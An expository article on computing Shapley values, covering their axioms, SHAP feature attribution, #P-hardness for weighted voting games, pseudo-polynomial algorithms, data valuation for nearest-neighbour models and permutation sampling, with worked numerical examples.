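# The computational cost of Shapley values: exact computation, and when approximation is guaranteed

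## The Shapley value and the cost of computing it directly

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced total among the members of a group. Each member receives the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the group could have assembled. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can obtain together and how they might share it. Economists use it to share costs, and political scientists use it to measure voting power. In machine learning it is a popular way to measure how much each input of a model contributed to a particular prediction, most often under the name SHAP. The number of steps needed to compute the value directly from its definition doubles with each additional member, so anyone working with more than a few dozen inputs generally has to estimate the values and needs to know how far off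 the estimates can be.

### A game with three players

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players. Game theorists call the subset a coalition and v(S) its worth, and they set the worth of the empty coalition to 0. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes this as a reduced form because it omits the strategic choices behind the payoffs. The same mathematics can therefore be applied to both parliaments and regression models.

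Suppose a game has three players, A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, so either one alone is worth 6, and the two together are still worth 6. C adds 4 to any coalition it joins. If v(S) is the worth of coalition S, then v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 6, v(C) = 4, and v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 10.

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in worth when the player joins it. A contributes 6 to the empty coalition, 0 to B, and 6 to C. Three players can join in six orders, and in each order everyone makes exactly one marginal contribution:

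| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4. Whichever duplicate arrives first collects the 6, and each arrives first half the time.

Some of this work is repetition. In the orders A, B, C and B, A, C, player C joins the same coalition and adds the same amount. If S is the set of players who arrive before player i, and s is their number, they can arrange themselves in s! ways and the players still to come in (n − s − 1)! ways. Collecting equal terms turns the average over orders into a sum over the coalitions without i, each with a weight p_s that depends only on its size:

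$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p_s\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr), \qquad p_s = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-player coalition, and 1/3 for the two-player coalition. The sum for A is 6/3 + 0/6 + 6/6 + 0/3 = 3. The sum for C is 4/3 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 4/3 = 4.

Shapley derived the rule from conditions that a division ought to meet, and proved that exactly one division meets them all. Serrano lists four conditions. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(N), the worth of the full group. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who contribute the same to every coalition. Additivity requires a player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's shares in each. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a player who adds nothing to any coalition.

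These conditions determine the values in the example without any averaging. The game v is the sum of one game that is worth 6 whenever A or B is present and another that is worth 4 whenever C is. In the first, C is a dummy and the other two are interchangeable, so A and B get 3 each. In the second, A and B are dummies, so C gets 4. By additivity, the values in v are therefore 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. (Shapley's own version, which Sobolev reproduces in *Shapley value*, has only three axioms, because its efficiency condition already excludes payments to dummies.) Serrano regards additivity as the axiom with the least normative content. It is also not needed, since Peyton Young proved in 1985 that efficiency and symmetry determine the same rule if a player's share may depend only on that player's marginal contributions.

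### From a prediction to a game

A trained model must be turned into a game before its Shapley values can be computed, because the model takes a complete list of feature values, whereas v takes a set of players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a player. A present feature keeps its value from the input being explained, such as a particular loan applicant's income. An absent feature is harder to represent, because most models cannot run with a missing value.

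Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed an answer and gave it the name SHAP. The worth of a coalition S is the output one would expect from the model on knowing the features in S and nothing else:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\,]$$

Here f is the model, x is the input being explained and X is a random input from the population. Subtracting the average prediction gives the empty coalition a value of 0 without changing any marginal contribution. Efficiency then means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction with all features known and the prediction with none, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains.

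The three-player game arises in this way. Suppose a model computes 6a + 4c from three features a, b and c, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Feature b is a copy of a, as when a dataset holds the same measurement in two columns, and c is independent of both. When all three features are +1, the prediction is 10, compared with an average of 0. The expected prediction is 6 given a alone, and also 6 given b alone, since b reveals a. The resulting worths are those of A, B and C above, so feature b receives an attribution of 3 even though the model's formula does not contain it.

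Whether that is a sensible result depends on what the attribution is for, and other ways of filling in absent features avoid it. The conditional rule, which is the one in the formula, draws the absent values from inputs that agree with the known ones. The marginal rule draws them from the data without regard to the known ones. A baseline rule copies them from one fixed reference input. One can also dispense with filling in and train a separate model on each subset of the features. For the model 6a + 4c the results differ:

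| Rule for absent features | Worth of b alone | Values of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 6 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Marginal | 0 | 6, 0, 4 |
| Baseline with every feature at 0 | 0 | 6, 0, 4 |
| Baseline with every feature at −1 | 0 | 12, 0, 8 |
| A new model for each subset | 6 | 3, 3, 4 |

Moving the baseline from 0 to −1 changes even the total, because the comparison is now with a prediction of −10. (The last row assumes that each new model predicts as well as its features allow.)

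Published methods use all of these approaches, which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) catalogues. IME, an early method, trained separate models in its 2009 version and drew absent values from a uniform distribution in its 2010 version. Quantitative Input Influence draws each absent feature independently from its own distribution. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists SHAP's definition as conditional and its practical implementation, KernelSHAP, as marginal. For text and images, the usual baseline is a placeholder. For example, the benchmark games of *shapiq* (2024), a software library for Shapley values and interactions, replace each missing word or image patch with a mask token.

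In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, of which the fitted model used three. The conditional rule, applied to the training data as it stood, gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while the baseline rule gave them zero. They conclude that the choice of rule makes Shapley's uniqueness theorem meaningless for explanation. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that every variant satisfies the axioms for its own game, and that the conditional game identifies the information a prediction depends on, while the marginal game identifies the inputs the model's formula uses. Both positions are compatible with the theorem, which applies only to a fixed v. An approximation guarantee likewise applies to the Shapley values of one particular game, and changing the fill-in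 rule can alter the structure on which the guarantee depends.

### Counting the evaluations

A set of n features has 2^n subsets, or coalitions. Each feature has 2^(n−1) marginal contributions, but these are all calculated from the same 2^n values of v, so 2^n evaluations are enough for all the features (or one fewer, since the empty coalition needs no evaluation). That means 1,048,576 coalitions for 20 features, about 1.07 billion for 30, and about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100. At a million coalitions a second, these would take about one second, 18 minutes and 40 quadrillion years respectively. Going through every order in which the features can join would take far longer, since 20 features have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

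Direct computation can take much more work than the number of coalitions suggests. A baseline rule requires one model run per coalition. The marginal rule averages v(S) over many background inputs, so with 100 of them, explaining a single 20-feature prediction takes about 105 million runs. Training a separate model for each subset of the 20 features would mean over a million training runs. The conditional rule averages over inputs that match the known feature values, but there may be almost none. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, a height that hardly anyone else in the data will share exactly. One then has to fit another model to supply the missing values or to predict the expectation directly.

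An attribution can therefore have two separate sources of error. The expected outputs that define v may only be estimates, and the algorithm that computes Shapley values from v may evaluate only some of the coalitions. Results on the complexity of Shapley values usually concern the second source and take each v(S) as exact. This is a strong assumption for the conditional game, because outside simple synthetic cases nobody knows the true expectations, so the estimates cannot be checked against them.

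### Queries and explicit descriptions

The difficulty of the second step depends on what the algorithm receives. In the query model, it can learn about v only by naming a coalition and getting back its worth, one coalition at a time. *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, by Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, uses this model, in which an algorithm is efficient if the number of queries it makes is polynomial in n, meaning bounded by a fixed power such as n² or n³. Anyone who explains a commercial model through its public interface is in the same position, because they can only submit modified inputs and read the predictions.

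The algorithm can instead receive an explicit description of the game, such as a decision tree, a logical formula or the weights of a network. Polynomial time then means polynomial in the length of that description. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) study which kinds of model become easier to explain when their internal structure is known.

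A short description of a game can make it possible to compute Shapley values without listing every coalition. Serrano considers a parliament with one party of 35 seats and five of 13 each, where 51 votes pass a law and a coalition is worth 1 if it has them and 0 otherwise. The six seat counts and the 51-vote threshold specify the game. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one exactly when two or three small parties have arrived before it, so it must come third or fourth of six. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/3, and by symmetry the small parties get 2/15 each. This calculation avoids listing the 64 coalitions, but it relies on the five small parties being identical. For voting games with arbitrary seat numbers, exact computation is intractable despite the short description.

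Impossibility results also differ between the two settings. With queries, one can sometimes prove without unproved assumptions that no algorithm succeeds, because two games with different Shapley values give the same answers to every query the algorithm has time to make. With an explicit description, all the information is available from the start, so any obstacle is the time needed to compute the answer. Impossibility results in this setting generally rest on unproved but widely believed assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

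### Measures of error and of difficulty

An estimate has additive error at most ε if it differs from the true value by at most ε, and relative error at most ε if it differs by at most ε times the size of the true value. For player C, whose value is 4, an additive error of 0.5 allows estimates from 3.5 to 4.5, and a relative error of 10% allows 3.6 to 4.4. For a feature whose true value is 0.01, the same additive error allows −0.49 to 0.51, so the estimate may even have the wrong sign, while a relative error of 10% allows only 0.009 to 0.011. If the true value is zero, a relative guarantee requires an estimate of exactly zero. Additive error also depends on units, so a tolerance of 0.5 is 100 times looser for a price in dollars than for the same price in cents.

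*The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) gives a case from logic in which only the additive guarantee is achievable. The task is to estimate the fraction of all true-or-false assignments that satisfy a formula. Trying random assignments and counting successes quickly gives the fraction to within 0.01. But if the formula has 50 variables and a single satisfying assignment, the fraction is about 10^−15 and the sample will almost certainly contain no successes. The estimate is then zero, which has a tiny additive error but a relative error of 100%. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) describes the gap property, which lets many Shapley computations avoid this problem. It holds when every value is either zero or at least 1/p(n), for some polynomial p. It is then feasible to make the additive error small enough to give a relative guarantee as well.

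A randomized algorithm can return a poor estimate by chance, so its guarantee comes with a confidence level 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, the estimate misses its error bound in at most 5% of runs. At the same confidence level, a separate guarantee for each player is weaker than one that covers all players together. With 100 features as players and a separate 95% guarantee for each, up to five estimates per run can miss their bounds on average.

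A fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) combines these requirements. It is a randomized algorithm that reaches any relative error ε the user chooses, with high probability, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (2022) also requires the time to be polynomial in log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and distinguishes an additive version from the relative one. Without a qualifier, the term normally refers to relative error. A running time of n²/ε² steps meets the definition. With 100 players, that is a million steps for a 10% error and four million for a 5% error. A running time of n^(1/ε) steps is polynomial in n for each fixed ε, but it doesn't meet the definition because it is exponential in 1/ε. With 100 players and a 10% error, the algorithm would take 10^20 steps.

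The standard evidence that exact computation is infeasible is #P-hardness (pronounced "sharp P"). #P is a class of counting problems, and a typical one is counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. For example, 4 of the 8 possible assignments satisfy "(x or y) and (not-x or z)". If x is true, z must be true and y can be either, which gives two. If x is false, y must be true and z can be either, which gives two more. Counting is easy with three variables, but every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Computer scientists believe that no #P-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

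A #P-hard problem can still have an FPRAS. Arenas and colleagues give the example of formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of alternatives such as "x and y, or else not-x and z". Counting their satisfying assignments exactly is #P-hard, yet an FPRAS for the count has existed since 1989. A proof that exact Shapley values are hard to compute therefore doesn't show whether a good approximation is possible, and one has to settle that separately for each kind of game.

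### Monotone, submodular and supermodular games

The kinds that matter most differ in how a player's marginal contribution behaves. A game is monotone if adding a player never lowers the worth of a coalition. It is submodular if a player's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows, which economists know as diminishing returns. In symbols, for any coalition S inside a larger coalition T, and any player i outside T,

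$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)$$

If the inequality is reversed, the game is supermodular (also called convex), and a player adds at least as much to the larger coalition as to the smaller. Liben-Nowell and colleagues also give an equivalent condition that doesn't refer to individual players: v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for every pair of coalitions S and T.

The game of A, B and C is monotone, since no entry in the table of orders is negative. It is also submodular, because no player's contribution rises as the coalition grows. A adds 6 when B is absent and 0 when B is present, whatever C does. The same holds for B with respect to A, and C always adds 4. The game is not supermodular, because A and B together are worth 6 and supermodularity would require at least 12. If each player were charged an entry fee of 1, the game would still be submodular but no longer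 monotone, as A would lower the worth of a coalition that already had B. The Shapley values of A, B and C would drop to 2, 2 and 3.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues cite a game on a network as an example of a supermodular game. The players are the nodes, each link carries a non-negative benefit, and a coalition is worth the total benefit of the links between its members. A node that joins a coalition adds the benefit of its links to the existing members, so its contribution never falls as the coalition grows. The Shapley values follow from the axioms. Each link can be treated as a separate game in which its two ends are interchangeable and every other node is a dummy, so each node receives half the total benefit of its links. Many games are neither supermodular nor submodular. In a majority vote among three voters, a voter adds 0 on arriving first, 1 on arriving second and 0 on arriving third,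 so the contribution rises and then falls, although the game is still monotone.

In a submodular game, a player's marginal contribution is largest when it joins first and smallest when it joins last. The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it lies between these two bounds, which take only a few queries to compute. For C, v(C) and v(ABC) − v(AB) are both 4, so its Shapley value is 4. For A, the bounds are 6 and 0, which are too far apart to determine its actual value of 3.

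## Why exact computation is intractable

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for large games for two separate reasons. First, an algorithm that can only query the values of coalitions has to query all of them, because every coalition affects the answer. Second, even with a complete and short description of the game, there may be no fast way to compute the Shapley values from it.

### One unseen coalition

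The formula for the Shapley value is a sum over marginal contributions. Collecting its terms by coalition instead gives the influence of each single worth. If T is a nonempty coalition with t members, the coefficient of v(T) in the Shapley value of player i is

$$\frac{(t-1)!\,(n-t)!}{n!}\ \text{ if } i \in T, \qquad -\frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}\ \text{ if } i \notin T.$$

In the Shapley value of a member of T, v(T) has a positive coefficient, because that player can be the one who completes T. For a player outside T, the coefficient is negative, because v(T) is what the coalition had before that player joined. Neither coefficient is ever zero. In the game of A, B and C, the coefficient of v(AB) is 1/6 for A and for B, and −1/3 for C. Raising v(AB) from 6 to 6.6 while keeping the other coalition values fixed changes the Shapley values of A, B and C from 3, 3 and 4 to 3.1, 3.1 and 3.8.

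Suppose an algorithm has queried every nonempty coalition except T. Two games that differ only in v(T) produce identical answers to these queries, so the algorithm returns the same output for both. But every player's Shapley value differs between the two games, so the output is wrong for at least one of them. Exact computation therefore takes all 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case, whether or not P = NP. Randomization does not solve this problem. If someone changes the value of one randomly chosen coalition in a 20-player game, an algorithm that makes 1,000 queries has about a one in a thousand chance of detecting the change.

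Liben-Nowell and colleagues contrast this sensitivity with the kernel, another rule for dividing the total. The kernel balances each player's best threat against each other player to leave with a different coalition. There are only about n² of these best threats, so a small change to one coalition's worth would probably not affect the kernel. For supermodular games, the kernel can be computed in polynomial time.

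The argument does need both games to be possible. An algorithm that knows the game to be additive, so that a coalition is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone, can stop after n queries. One might hope that submodularity narrows the possibilities in the same way, but it does not. Take the game in which a coalition is worth the square root of its size. Successive players add 1, 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 and so on, which makes the game strictly monotone and strictly submodular. To confirm that a game is submodular, it is enough to check that no player i adds more to S ∪ {j} than to S, for every coalition S and every pair of players i and j outside it. Each of these inequalities involves four coalitions, once each. With 20 players, the tightest one compares √19 − √18 with √20 − √19, which leaves a gap of 0.003. One can therefore move the worth of any single coalition up or down by 0.003,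 and the game remains monotone and submodular. An algorithm that has skipped that coalition cannot tell, even if it knows that the game is submodular. (The square of the coalition's size does the same job for supermodular games.)

However, the effect is very small. For a coalition of 10 players out of 20, the coefficient is 1/1,847,560 in absolute value, so a change of 0.003 shifts each Shapley value, which is about 0.22, by less than two billionths. The argument rules out only exact answers. Random sampling is a partial answer to the separate question of how close an algorithm can get with few queries.

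### Weighted majority games

An algorithm can avoid queries if it is given a description of the game. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) point out in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* that whether this helps depends on the form of the description. If the description lists all 2^n worths, computing the Shapley values is fast relative to the length of the list, but only because the list is exponentially long, so the interesting cases are games with short descriptions.

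In a weighted majority game, each player has a positive whole-number weight, and a coalition is worth 1 if its total weight reaches a quota and 0 otherwise. The parliament of one large and five small parties was one such game. In a game with five players of weights 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9 and a quota of 13, the player of weight 1 changes the outcome only by joining a coalition whose weights total exactly 12. The other four players can form 16 coalitions, and only the one with weights 3 and 9 has that total. The Shapley formula multiplies a player's contribution to a two-player coalition in a five-player game by 2!·2!/5!, so the lightest player's Shapley value is 1/30. If the player of weight 9 had weight 10 instead, no coalition would total 12 and the value would be 0.

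Finding that value requires knowing whether some of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 add up to 12. This is an instance of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check by adding it up, but a fast general method for deciding whether a solution exists would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Any subset-sum problem can be turned into a game in the same way. Each number becomes the weight of a player, an extra player has weight 1, and the quota is one more than the target. The extra player has a nonzero Shapley value exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target.

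In the example, the quota is half of the total weight of 26, so two opposing coalitions can both win (5 with 8, and 1 with 3 and 9). Published proofs avoid this by starting from subset-sum problems whose target is half the sum of the numbers. This special case is still NP-complete. Replacing the 8 with a 7 gives the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9, which sum to 24, so the target is 12 and the quota is 13 out of a total weight of 25. *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (Matsui and Matsui, 1998) uses this construction to prove that deciding whether the lightest player has a nonzero Shapley value is NP-complete.

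Computing the value is harder still, because it amounts to counting. In the new game, two pairs total 12, namely 3 with 9 and 5 with 7, so the Shapley value of the lightest player is 2/30. Anyone who knows this value can divide it by 1/30 and learn that there are two solutions. Deng and Papadimitriou start from subset-sum problems in which all solutions contain the same number of integers, say k. The value of the added player is then

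$$\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!} \times (\text{number of solutions}),$$

and a fast way to compute the value would be a fast way to count the solutions. Since that counting problem is #P-complete even with the restriction to equal sizes, the Shapley value of a weighted majority game is #P-hard.

Computing Shapley values for only the heaviest players is still hard. Matsui and Matsui start with players whose weights sum to M, add two players of weights M + 1 and M, and set the quota at 3M/2 + 1. The two added players have different Shapley values exactly when some of the original weights sum to M/2. If the original weights are 3, 5, 7 and 9, the added players have weights 25 and 24, and the quota is 37. Their Shapley values are 1/3 and 4/15, and the difference of 1/15 comes entirely from the two pairs of original weights that sum to 12.

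### Why relative error fails as well

#P-hardness by itself leaves room for a good approximation, as the example of formulas in disjunctive normal form showed. Weighted majority games leave none if the error is relative, and the reason is the possibility of a zero. If the true value is 0, an estimate with relative error below 100% must be 0. If the true value is positive, the estimate must be positive too. So an algorithm that promised no more than to be within 99% of the true value would still solve every subset-sum problem. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can do this, and an FPRAS would require NP-complete problems to have fast randomized algorithms, which computer scientists also think unlikely. Formulas in disjunctive normal form escape because zeros are easy to recognise there: such a formula has a satisfying assignment as soon as one of its alternatives does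 not contradict itself.

This applies to the lightest player. In the second construction, the heavy players can both have large values that are close together. An estimate with a small relative error may not distinguish them, so the construction is an obstacle only to exact computation.

Approximations with additive guarantees exist for these games, but they cannot distinguish zero from nonzero Shapley values, because nonzero values can be tiny. For example, if a player of weight 1 faces 100 others, and exactly one coalition of 50 of them has the critical total, the player's Shapley value is about 10^−31.

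Weighted majority games, like the majority vote among three voters, are monotone but in general neither submodular nor supermodular. Monotonicity alone is therefore not enough for a guarantee on relative error, even with a full description of the game.

### Small weights and pseudo-polynomial time

The hardness proofs depend on large numbers. If the weights are small, many coalitions have the same total, and it is possible to count them without listing them. The method is a dynamic program, which builds up the answer to a large problem from a table of answers to smaller ones. Let c(s, w) be the number of coalitions with s members and total weight w, not counting the player i whose value one wants. The table starts with a single entry, c(0, 0) = 1, for the empty coalition. Each other player j then enters in turn, and every coalition either leaves j out or includes j:

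$$c_{\text{new}}(s, w) = c_{\text{old}}(s, w) + c_{\text{old}}(s-1,\, w-w_j).$$

With the weights 3, 5, 7 and 9, the entry for two members and a total of 12 becomes 1 when 7 enters, because of the pair 5 and 7, and rises to 2 when 9 enters, because of 3 and 9. The table doesn't record which pairs they are. Player i turns a losing coalition into a winning one exactly when its total lies between q − w_i and q − 1, where q is the quota, so the Shapley value is

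$$\phi_i = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \sum_{w=q-w_i}^{q-1} c(s, w).$$

The table has about n rows and q columns and is updated once for each of the n − 1 other players, which takes on the order of n²q additions. Repeating this for every player takes on the order of n³q additions. *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (Uno, 2003) reduced the total time for all players to the order of n²q.

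Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, report results of this method for the United States Electoral College. They treat it as a game of 51 players with between 3 and 54 votes each and a quota of 270. It has about 2 × 10^15 coalitions, including some 51 trillion winning coalitions that would lose if any one member left. The table for one player needs about 700,000 additions. A program by Ogawa computed the exact Shapley values and two other measures of voting power in a few minutes on a 1990s workstation. The largest player, with 10.0% of the votes, has a Shapley value of 0.108, and each of the smallest, with 0.56%, has 0.0054.

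None of this contradicts #P-hardness, because the algorithm is pseudo-polynomial: its running time is polynomial in the value of the quota, not in the number of digits needed to write it. Fifty-one weights of 30 digits each fit on a single page, but their table would need around 10^30 columns. Adding one digit to every weight would make the table ten times wider while only slightly lengthening the input.

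Exact computation is also feasible with large weights if only a few different ones occur. *A Randomized Method for the Shapley Value for the Voting Game*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, lists voting games with up to three kinds of player whose exact values are feasible to compute. The worth of a coalition then depends only on how many players of each kind it contains. With 20 players of each of three weights, there are 21³ = 9,261 possible combinations of counts, however many digits the weights have.

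*The Shapley Value in Knapsack Budgeted Games* (Bhagat, Kim and colleagues, 2014) states the general principle behind both shortcuts. If a player contributes the same amount to many coalitions, one can group the coalitions by that contribution, count how many of each size are in each group, and compute the player's marginal contribution once per group. The running time then depends on the number of groups and on how fast one can count the coalitions in them.

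Evaluating v for one coalition is a simple addition in a voting game, but it is itself a hard problem in the knapsack games that Bhagat and colleagues study. Each player has a length and a weight, and a coalition's value is the largest total weight of any subset of its members that fits into a bin of fixed length. Finding v(N) is the classical knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Since the Shapley values add up to v(N), computing all of them must be at least as hard, as it would be for any other rule that divides exactly v(N). The query model avoids this difficulty because it doesn't count the work of computing each v(S), but the number of coalitions remains a problem in both settings.

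### Nearest neighbours as voters

Weighted votes also occur inside machine-learning models. In data valuation, the players are training examples, and the worth of a set of examples is the performance of a model trained on it. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by a vote among the k training examples closest to it, and a weighted classifier gives closer examples more votes. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, by a reduction from weighted majority games, that computing exact Banzhaf values is #P-hard for weighted classifiers. The Banzhaf value is a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition equal weight when averaging a player's marginal contributions. They also give an exact algorithm that is pseudo-polynomial, like the table for voting games. Its time grows as Wkn²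 for n examples, where W is the largest total weight of k neighbours. If every neighbour has one vote, the time falls to nk².

Lyu and Peng (2026) proved in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* that computing the Shapley value of the weighted classifier is #P-hard when the weights are written in binary. If the weights take only W levels, their algorithm sorts the n examples by distance and then finds all their exact values in time proportional to Wk²n. W is 8 for three-bit weights and over four billion for 32-bit weights.

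Lyu and Peng mainly study regression, where the prediction is a weighted average of the neighbours' target values and the worth of a set is minus the squared error. Grouping sets by equal marginal contributions fails because almost no two sets give the same prediction. They group the sets by total weight instead, so that all the averages in a group have the same denominator. In one of their examples, four pairs of neighbours have total weight 3, and their weighted deviations from the correct answer are 0, 5, −4 and 1. The errors are a third of these, so the four worths sum to −(0 + 25 + 16 + 1)/9. For each group, the algorithm only has to store the number of sets, the sum of their deviations and the sum of the squared deviations. With five neighbours and eight weight levels, it takes 8.5 seconds per query for 100,000 training examples.

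Rounding the weights to a few levels makes W small, but it changes the game. For squared error, Lyu and Peng prove that the change in each value is at most proportional to the rounding step. In their experiments, rounding to 8 levels gave an average rank correlation of 0.962 with the original values (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.890 in the worst case. Voting games have no comparable guarantee, since changing a single weight from 9 to 10 was enough to change a value from 1/30 to 0.

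Some exact values in this setting are too long to write down. Lyu and Peng construct a case with one example of weight 1 whose target is off by 1, and m others with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, whose targets are right. If the others in a set have total weight A, adding the faulty example creates a squared error of 1/(1 + A)². Every total from 0 to 2^m − 1 occurs exactly once, so the value of the faulty example is a weighted sum of the fractions 1/1², 1/2², 1/3² and so on up to 1/(2^m)². Each prime number between 2^(m−1) and 2^m divides only one of the denominators, so nothing cancels it. From m = 18 on, the reduced fraction has a denominator of at least 2^(m−1) bits. For m = 30, a game of 31 examples, that is at least 67 megabytes for a single value. No algorithm can write out such a fraction quickly, even if P = NP. But the value can be approximated quickly. If b is at least the number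 of bits in each input number, getting within 2^−b of the value takes time polynomial in b and the number of examples.

With absolute error instead of squared error, the difficulty comes from the targets rather than the weights. Lyu and Peng prove that the values are then #P-hard even if all neighbours have equal votes, provided the targets are whole numbers in binary. They compare three games in which one example's target is t − 1, t and t + 1 respectively. For a whole number x, the quantity |x + 1| − 2|x| + |x − 1| is 2 if x is 0, and 0 otherwise. Combining the three Shapley values in the same way therefore counts the sets whose deviations cancel exactly, which is a subset-sum count. With squares in place of absolute values, the expression is 2 for every x, so it can't be used to detect when x is 0.

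### Games whose values can be read off

Deng and Papadimitriou paired their hardness result with a game whose Shapley values are easy to compute. It is the network game from the previous section, also called an induced subgraph game, in which each node's Shapley value is half the total weight of its links. Computing the values for all n nodes takes on the order of n² operations. The rule also holds for negative weights, which the earlier example didn't include. If A and B share a link of weight 4, B and C one of weight 2, and A and C one of weight −1, the values of A, B and C are 1.5, 3 and 0.5. The rule extends to links that join k players, each of whom receives 1/k of the link's weight.

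Network games are easier to solve than voting games because their worth is additive over links, so one can compute the Shapley values one link at a time and add them up. The weight of a coalition in a voting game is also additive, and if that weight were the coalition's worth, each player's Shapley value would be its own weight. But the coalition's worth depends on whether its weight meets a quota, so whether a player changes the outcome depends on the exact total weight of the other members.

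An algorithm designed for induced subgraph games also needs only a few queries. The worth of each pair of players is the weight of their link, so 190 queries, one per pair, determine a 20-player game. The argument about one unseen coalition does not apply, because changing the worth of a single coalition of three or more players would give a game that doesn't correspond to any network.

The Shapley value can be easy to compute in a game where other questions are hard. In network games with negative links, for example, it is NP-hard to decide whether the Shapley values lie in the core, meaning that every coalition receives at least what it is worth on its own. Deng and Papadimitriou note that the reverse is true of weighted majority games, where questions about the core are trivial but the Shapley value is hard to compute.

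### What hardness does not settle

A #P-hardness theorem for a class of games implies that no algorithm is fast on every game in the class, if the usual assumptions hold. A particular game may still be easy, as the Electoral College was, and the theorem does not show how common the hard cases are. Similarly, the hardness of computing SHAP values for a class of models doesn't determine how hard it is to explain one trained model.

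Large weights are necessary for a hard voting game but not sufficient. Suppose a player of weight 1 faces 59 others with weights 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^59, and the quota is an odd number between 3 and 2^60 − 1. The table for this game could have more than 10^18 columns, but the player's Shapley value can be computed without it. The player changes the outcome only by joining a coalition whose total weight is one below the quota. Exactly one coalition has that total, and its members can be read from the total's binary digits. If that coalition has s members, the player's Shapley value is s!(59 − s)!/60!.

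Hardness results also describe how running time grows with the number of players, so they don't rule out exact computation for small games. With 20 players, a computer can still go through every coalition if each evaluation is fast. For voting games with large weights, a faster method splits the players into two halves, lists the total weight of every coalition within each half, and matches the two lists. This takes on the order of n²·2^(n/2) steps for n players. With 50 players, each list has about 34 million entries, whereas the full game has about 10^15 coalitions. The method still takes exponential time, and with 100 players each list would have about 10^15 entries.

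## What random sampling guarantees and where it fails

A Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the players can join, so we can estimate it from a random sample of those orders. For a game with 100 players, this can take seconds instead of quadrillions of years. The estimate comes with a guarantee if we know in advance how widely a player's marginal contributions can vary. However, the guarantee limits only the additive error, so it is of little use for players whose values are small.

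### Averaging over random orders

Permutation sampling puts the players in a uniformly random order, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one contributes. It repeats this with m independent orders and estimates each player's Shapley value as the average of that player's m contributions. In the game of A, B and C, suppose the first two random orders are C, A, B and A, B, C. In both, A adds 6, B adds 0 and C adds 4, so the estimates are 6, 0 and 4. If the third order is B, C, A, the estimates become 4, 2 and 4. The estimates always add up to 10 because the contributions in each order add up to v(N).

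One order of n players takes n evaluations, one for each group formed as the players join, from the first player alone to the full group. Each result is used twice, as the worth after one player joins and before the next one does. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, point out that this halves the number of evaluations compared with evaluating two coalitions for every player. Since the full group's worth, v(N), is the same in every order, each order after the first needs only n − 1 new evaluations.

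All orders are equally likely, so a player's expected contribution in a random order is its Shapley value. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. It also converges to the true value as the number of sampled orders, m, grows. If a player's contribution has standard deviation σ across the orders, the standard error of the estimate is σ/√m. Player A contributes 0 or 6 with equal probability, so σ is 3, and the standard error is 0.3 after 100 orders and 0.03 after 10,000. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many orders.

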